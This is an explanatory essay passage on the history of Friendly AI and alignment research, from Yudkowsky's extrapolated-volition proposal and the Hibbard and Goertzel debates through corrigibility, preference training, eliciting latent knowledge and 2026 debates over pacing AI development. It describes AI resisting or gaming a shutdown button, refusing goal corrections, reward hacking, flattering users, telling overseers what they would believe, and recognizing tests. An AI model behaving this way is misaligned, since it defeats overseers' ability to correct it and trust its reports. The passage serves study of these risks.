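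Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligent AI should estimate what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Where they conflicted, a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. He gave no formula for weighing wishes, but if the AI simply added up their strength, the minority would have to care more than six times as much as the majority.

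The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it calculates an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to make people eat cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying all cheesecake. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

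Kurzweil wanted AI to reflect a short list of present values. Extrapolation needs no such list and leaves room for moral progress. Yudkowsky and colleagues later observed that an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. An AI designed to pursue what the people of 1800 would have wanted with more knowledge and reflection might have rejected slavery before they did.

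The same feature makes the proposal dangerous, because an AI could overrule what everyone says they want on the basis of a calculation no human can check. Yudkowsky recognized this danger in humans. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's true will while Fred protested, because people are bad at such judgments and too fond of running other people's lives. He thought a superintelligent AI needed different precautions. But an AI can safely overrule Fred only if it is already Friendly and extrapolates well, and Fred has no way to tell whether it does. People might also keep disagreeing however much they learned, which would leave the AI little to act on.

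Yudkowsky warned that people most enjoyed arguing about which goal to choose, but that this was not the hardest part of the problem. He thought that keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrote itself was relatively straightforward in theory. The hardest part, he thought, was giving the AI a goal it could pursue without wiping out humanity. For example, if people rewarded an AI by pressing a button when it pleased them, it might fill the solar system with computer memory to record an ever larger reward. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

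### The dispute over training AI on happiness

In 2001, Hibbard had proposed something close to the smiling AI. He wanted engineers to train simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The engineers would then build the trained recognizer into more intelligent machines as their basic motive, and those machines would learn to do whatever made people happy.

Yudkowsky criticized this plan in his 2006 chapter. He told a story, probably apocryphal, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on their tests, but the photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. A recognizer trained on smiling people might likewise respond to a microscopic picture of a smile. While the machine was weak, it could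 get its reward only by pleasing people, so it would appear to work, but once it became superintelligent it could manufacture the pictures instead.

Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. He was right that Yudkowsky had assumed a crude version of the plan. But a recognizer can be accurate on everything its designers test and still fail on something made to deceive it. Some image classifiers now match people on ordinary photographs, yet researchers can fool them by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A superintelligent machine rewarded by such a recognizer would have a strong incentive to look for the recognizer's mistakes.

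A perfect recognizer would not be enough either. A machine designed to make people happy could drug them or alter their brains, like the AI in the 2001 story that offers to rewire its programmer. The recognizer would correctly classify these people as happy, because they really would be.

Companies now do something closer to Hibbard's plan when they train language models on people's ratings. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users supports Yudkowsky's general point that a machine learns to produce whatever its training rewards. But OpenAI could withdraw that update because the machine was still weak, and Yudkowsky's smiley-face example leaves out the possibility of catching the problem at that stage.

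### Goertzel's choice between two AIs

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it appeared, but he did not share its aim of keeping the future humane. Goertzel (2004) wrote in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* that humanity's time as "Kings of the Earth" was almost inevitably ending, and he looked for values that could guide a universe full of minds unlike ours.

Goertzel first considered maximizing happiness, but this might reduce the universe to one endless wave of pleasure, with no thought or life. He therefore added growth, by which he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He admitted that this combination was "definitely not Friendly" in Yudkowsky's sense, because humans are far from the happiest or most complex beings that could exist, and an AI might replace them with something better. He then added a third aim, that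 conscious beings should be free to choose their own destinies, and called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth.

An AI cannot maximize three things at once, so it has to weigh them against one another:

value = (*a* × happiness) + (*b* × growth) + (*c* × choice)

People's survival could then depend on *c*. Suppose that replacing humanity would add 10 units of happiness and growth combined and remove 2 units of choice. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the AI would spare humanity only if *c* is more than 5. Goertzel did not say what the weights should be, but he did say that when two beings want incompatible things, the AI should side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. If people wanted to keep the Earth and a population of happier, faster-growing machines wanted it too, that rule would favor the machines.

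Goertzel's alternative was an AI dictator with stability as a main goal. It would keep the peace, make people prosperous, and prevent anyone from creating dangerously advanced technology. This amounts to Joy's relinquishment enforced by a machine, which would answer Yudkowsky's objection that humanity could never enforce a ban. But somebody would have to build a very powerful AI that reliably pursued the right goal, which is the problem relinquishment was supposed to avoid. Goertzel called the dictator "AI Big Brother" and the growing, freedom-respecting AI "AI Buddha." He tentatively preferred the Buddha, but wanted much more research on simpler AIs before anyone chose.

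Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast combined elements of both. He thought a Friendly superintelligence might become a kind of operating system for the solar system, making it physically impossible to harm people without their consent and otherwise leaving them alone. He presented this as his personal guess and wanted the AI to decide whether it was a good idea.

### The design nobody built

Yudkowsky called part of his 2001 theory very tentative. He expected it to become more reliable after a year or two, once people were building research systems based on it, but that did not happen. Even his 2004 revision was soon out of date. He joked in it that he planned to have an unexpected insight in late June, then added a note that the insight had taken two days. He later disowned the original design, telling readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person whose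 opinions he did not share.

In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the institute restated Friendly AI without most of the original design, including shapers, anchors and causal validity. They kept the idea that an AI should learn human values by studying people, and argued that an AI with good goals would want to keep them. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. This reasoning explains why good goals might last, but it also implies that an AI with bad goals would refuse changes that improved them.

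Nine years after *Creating Friendly AI*, nobody had a working Friendly AI. The only available examples of systems that could rewrite themselves and keep their goals were "theoretical toy systems." One was the Gödel machine, a program that, under certain assumptions, makes the best possible improvements to itself and can prove that they are the best.

The design also fits poorly with how AI developed. Yudkowsky expected programmers to build a goal system in which every lesser aim visibly served Friendliness, so that they could add a feature such as uncertainty about the goal. Developers now train large neural networks, whose goals emerge from that training. They can train a language model to say that its goals may be mistaken and that it welcomes correction. But it might not act on those words when the stakes are high, since models often give advice that does not match the values they state.

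Trained networks also make it harder to confirm an AI's goals by looking inside it. Yudkowsky and colleagues used the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone inspecting its code could not have predicted that it would win, but could have seen that it was searching for winning moves. A language model, by contrast, contains billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. Researchers can interpret some of the patterns in them, such as the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o, but they cannot yet determine the whole system's goals.

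## How far the missing defense led to alignment research

Nobody builds AI from Yudkowsky's 2001 design for Friendly AI, but the problem he was working on, how to give a machine goals that are good for people, is now studied in a field called alignment. There is strong evidence that Friendly AI arose in the same debate as Kurzweil's program of defenses, but little sign that Kurzweil's lack of a defense against hostile AI caused anyone to begin work on it. The missing defense may only explain why Friendly AI looks appealing in hindsight. Describing alignment as a search for the defense Kurzweil lacked confuses these three claims.

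### What came first

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. Kurzweil first conceded in 2005 that purely technical strategies would fail against strong AI, so his concession cannot have prompted either. In the same discussion, he credited Yudkowsky with the demand for zero nonrecoverable errors, so on that point Friendly AI influenced Kurzweil.

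The gap existed before the concession, though. Joy had dismissed shields against robots in a few lines in April 2000, and Kurzweil's reply that year proposed no safeguard against them. Yudkowsky knew this debate and answered Joy in his 2001 design, so he could have noticed the gap.

But he had been making proposals for an AI since 1997, three years before Joy's essay. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes the institute's original mission as building safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do. Anyone who plans to build a superintelligent machine has to decide what goals to give it, whether or not others have a defense against it. Friendly AI seems to have grown mainly out of the plan to build such a machine.

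### Yudkowsky's own account

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how he changed his mind. He grew up loving technology and thought the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, was indestructible. He came to accept that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but still assumed that any superintelligence people survived long enough to build would be too smart to go wrong. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he did not really believe he could fail, and he compared himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt.

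In late 2002 he reached what he called an insight into optimization, the search for whatever best satisfies some goal. He concluded that his 1997 proposals, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything, would have led to disaster. He had defended the risk with careful arguments, and he now saw that good arguments for taking a risk do not reduce it.

He mentions neither Joy nor Kurzweil in this account, nor any failed search for a defense. The omission is not conclusive, because he was writing six years later about a personal mistake and had no particular reason to list his influences. Still, the account is the best available evidence of his motives, and it suggests that they came from his own plans for building an AI.

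The debate over defenses did give him a reason to hurry AI development. In January 2001 he was arguing that shields against nanotechnology would probably fail and that people should therefore build AI first. The missing defense in that argument was against nanobots, not AI, and his later caution about AI gave him a reason to slow down.

After 2002 he adopted a new rule: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Shane Legg, an AI researcher who would cofound DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. Legg expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that solved it before building anything would probably lose the race. Legg wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, because it was likely to be the one that mattered.

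Yudkowsky answered that developers could not add safety to an AI project as a separate part: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He and Legg both accepted that the first system might decide the outcome, but they disagreed about the value of partial safety. Legg thought a cautious developer should stay in the race, which makes sense if each precaution improves humanity's chances a little. But if the chances stay close to zero until someone solves the whole problem, a project slightly safer than its rivals gains almost nothing by winning.

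### Friends as well as rivals

The two camps were closely connected. Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, published Yudkowsky's introduction *What is Friendly AI?* in 2001. Kurzweil spoke in May 2006 at the first Singularity Summit, a Stanford University conference that the institute helped organize, and he later joined the institute's board of directors. These links support the claim that the two camps shared a debate. Most of them came after the 2001 design, however, so they help explain how Friendly AI found an audience but do little to explain its origins.

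Kurzweil's fame sometimes put people off. In the discussion below *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, one reader said his writings and public persona were a main reason they had long ignored such ideas. That reader began to take them seriously on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky held their debate. Another had dismissed them after finding a Wikipedia article full of Kurzweil's quotations and exponential graphs. These are only two anecdotes, but they show that some people reached the subject in spite of Kurzweil.

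The missing defense better explains why Friendly AI later appealed to people than where the idea came from. When Yudkowsky and colleagues introduced the idea in 2010, they began with Joy's call for restriction and offered well-designed AI as the alternative. They mentioned Kurzweil only as a source for the word "Singularity." Hibbard had noticed in 2005 that Kurzweil's book had a program against viruses and nanobots but none against AI. For a reader who has followed the argument that far, a proposal about the machine's goals is an obvious next step. That is a reason to find Friendly AI persuasive, but it doesn't show that anyone came to the idea this way.

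### Older and newer roots

The idea that a machine's disposition matters more than how it is confined goes back at least to 1965, when Good made his hopes for the first machine to surpass people depend on its being docile. Yudkowsky and colleagues opened their 2010 paper by citing Good and recommended three papers by Bostrom for further reading.

In two of those papers, from 2002 and 2003, Bostrom made a case that did not depend on Yudkowsky's design. He warned in the first that people might give a superintelligence the wrong goals by mistake. The second contains his best-known example, a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its only goal is to make paperclips. Burden explains why telling the machine to make only a million paperclips and then shut down would not solve the problem. The machine could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly, so it would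 have a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting them again.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Burden suggests that the book's publicity contributed to the later growth in research and funding. Bostrom had also taken part in the arguments about nanotechnology, so his work is further evidence of a shared debate. But his work also let academics take up the subject without being interested in either Kurzweil or Friendly AI.

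Alignment research also grew out of machine learning. Neural networks began to improve rapidly around 2012, and researchers soon saw small versions of the problem in their own experiments, which they could recognize without a theory of superintelligence. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and it scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

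Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was at OpenAI at the time and had just coauthored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its examples were modest, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls that he entered AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research and had begun working on AI's risks by 2016. Many people came to alignment this way, through the behavior of real systems.

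### From designed goals to trained ones

Researchers kept the central idea of Friendly AI, that a capable machine's goals matter more than the measures used to contain it. They also kept the aim of building an AI that lets people correct it, a property they call corrigibility, but this proved harder than Yudkowsky had hoped.

In 2015 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and others at the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied an AI with a shutdown button. Burden summarizes the difficulty, which a few invented numbers make clearer. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points to the AI:

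- If being shut down is worth 2 points, the AI will try to keep people from pressing the button.
- If it is worth 15, the AI will misbehave until somebody presses it.
- If it is worth exactly 10, the AI becomes reckless. A gamble with an even chance of 16 points or nothing is worth 8 on average, so an AI without a button would refuse it. An AI with a button can gamble, force a shutdown whenever it loses, and average 13.

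While theorists worked on such puzzles, the companies moved to training. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Amodei, published the basic method in 2017. They showed a person two short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *r* that predicted the answers:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

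If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. If A leads by three points, the prediction is 95 percent. The robot then practiced whatever earned a high score. It learned to do a backflip, without a programmer having to define one, from about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour to make.

Developers later applied this method to language models, and some added written principles. In Anthropic's 2022 version, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. A model also makes many of the comparisons that people used to make. The principles resemble the explicit rules that Hall distrusted, but the model learns from examples of applying them rather than following them line by line.

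Yudkowsky and colleagues had argued in 2010 that an AI should learn human values by studying people, so training on feedback carries out part of their plan. But in 2008 Yudkowsky had also wanted an exact definition of Friendliness and a mathematical proof that the AI had it at the start, provided that its chips worked properly. The companies gave up that guarantee, and nobody has anything like it for a language model.

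People's ratings can still teach a model to do better than the people who supply them. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil explains that a neural network can exceed 90 percent accuracy even if only 60 percent of its training labels are correct, because random mistakes cancel out. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of judging a case correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But mistakes that most people share do not cancel out. OpenAI found in 2025, for example, that users who like flattery push a model toward it.

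### Kurzweil on alignment in 2024

Kurzweil's 2024 book has a twenty-page chapter on peril. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an article adapted from the book, Kurzweil (2024) tells readers to stop "pinning our hopes on the unstable distinction between humans and AI" and to focus on making AI safe and aligned with humanity's well-being. He attended a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, that drew up principles for beneficial AI, and he credits some of those principles with influencing governments and companies.

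He also endorses a technical strategy, which he had ruled out in 2005. He accepts that people will be unable to follow most of a superintelligent AI's decisions even if it explains them, just as the best Go player could not fully understand a far stronger program's reasoning. He therefore finds promise in research on "eliciting latent knowledge," which aims to make an AI report everything relevant that it knows.

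The researchers who named this problem illustrated it with an AI that guards a diamond. People can watch the diamond only through a camera, which a thief might fool. They train the AI to answer questions about the diamond and reward it when its answers match what they can check. An AI that reports what it knows will get the full reward, but so will one that says whatever a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera is wrong, and people cannot check those answers. Kurzweil does not say how researchers would tell the two AIs apart, and researchers have no general method for doing so.

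He has added alignment to his earlier fallbacks, but the rest of his case has changed little. He repeats that each step toward superintelligence must win market acceptance, and that AI will reflect human values because in an important sense it "will *be* us." He still considers protecting and improving human institutions the most important way to keep AI safe.

Kurzweil also remains doubtful about restraint, because he thinks the idea of general intelligence is so broad that restricting any basic AI capability would be very difficult. Yet his main reason for optimism is that humanity had the wisdom not to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has built a reliable shield against a large nuclear attack, so this success came more from restraint and deterrence than from defense.

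### How well alignment works so far

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models the company had by July 2026, contains one of the most detailed public arguments that existing AI systems are safe. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its other measures would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company is thus less confident in those measures than in its models' goals, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

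METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

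Their review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. One weakness Anthropic itself lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, its behavior provides little evidence about its goals.

AI models' limited ability is only a temporary protection. In November, after receiving much more access, METR reviewed another part of the same report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again judged the risk of catastrophe low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If AI speeds up its own development, developers will have less time to find out whether their models' goals are good before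 the models become able to cause a catastrophe.

### Restraint returns

Yudkowsky no longer thinks anyone will solve the alignment problem in time. MIRI says there are "deep technical obstacles" to giving smarter-than-human AI the right goals and that the world is not on track to overcome them. In 2001 Yudkowsky considered relinquishment impossible, but in 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international agreement to halt work toward superintelligence.

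He could have reversed his position without becoming much more hopeful about bans. In the two gambles he compared in 2001, restraint was clearly worse, with a total risk of about 59 percent against 20 percent for going ahead. But if going ahead carries a 98 percent risk and a failed ban raises it to 99 percent, a ban with a 1 percent chance of success breaks even, and one with a 5 percent chance lowers the total risk to about 94 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how much the choice depends on how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved can accept every other assumption and still reject a ban.

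Amodei is much more optimistic, but he now wants to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up." This is close to Bostrom's differential technological development. In November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced development in general.

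He still rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits, reasons much like those Kurzweil, Merkle and More gave in 2000. He also thinks that carefully built AI will be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. He wants Anthropic to set an example that competitors will feel pressure to follow, but he denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI," which is roughly what Yudkowsky recommended in 2001.

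Anthropic has taken a first step by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month one.

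The company has also loosened some of its commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may want legislation because a company can choose not to pause when pausing is voluntary.

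Critics think Amodei's plan depends on alignment being fairly easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but doesn't really argue for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far too short for that, so Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

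OpenAI made its own proposal on the day Amodei's essay appeared. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, wanted AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

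This is a form of fine-grained relinquishment for AI, something neither Joy nor Kurzweil offered in 2000. It requires a way to measure a system's capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied within days that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, as the boat circling in its lagoon did.
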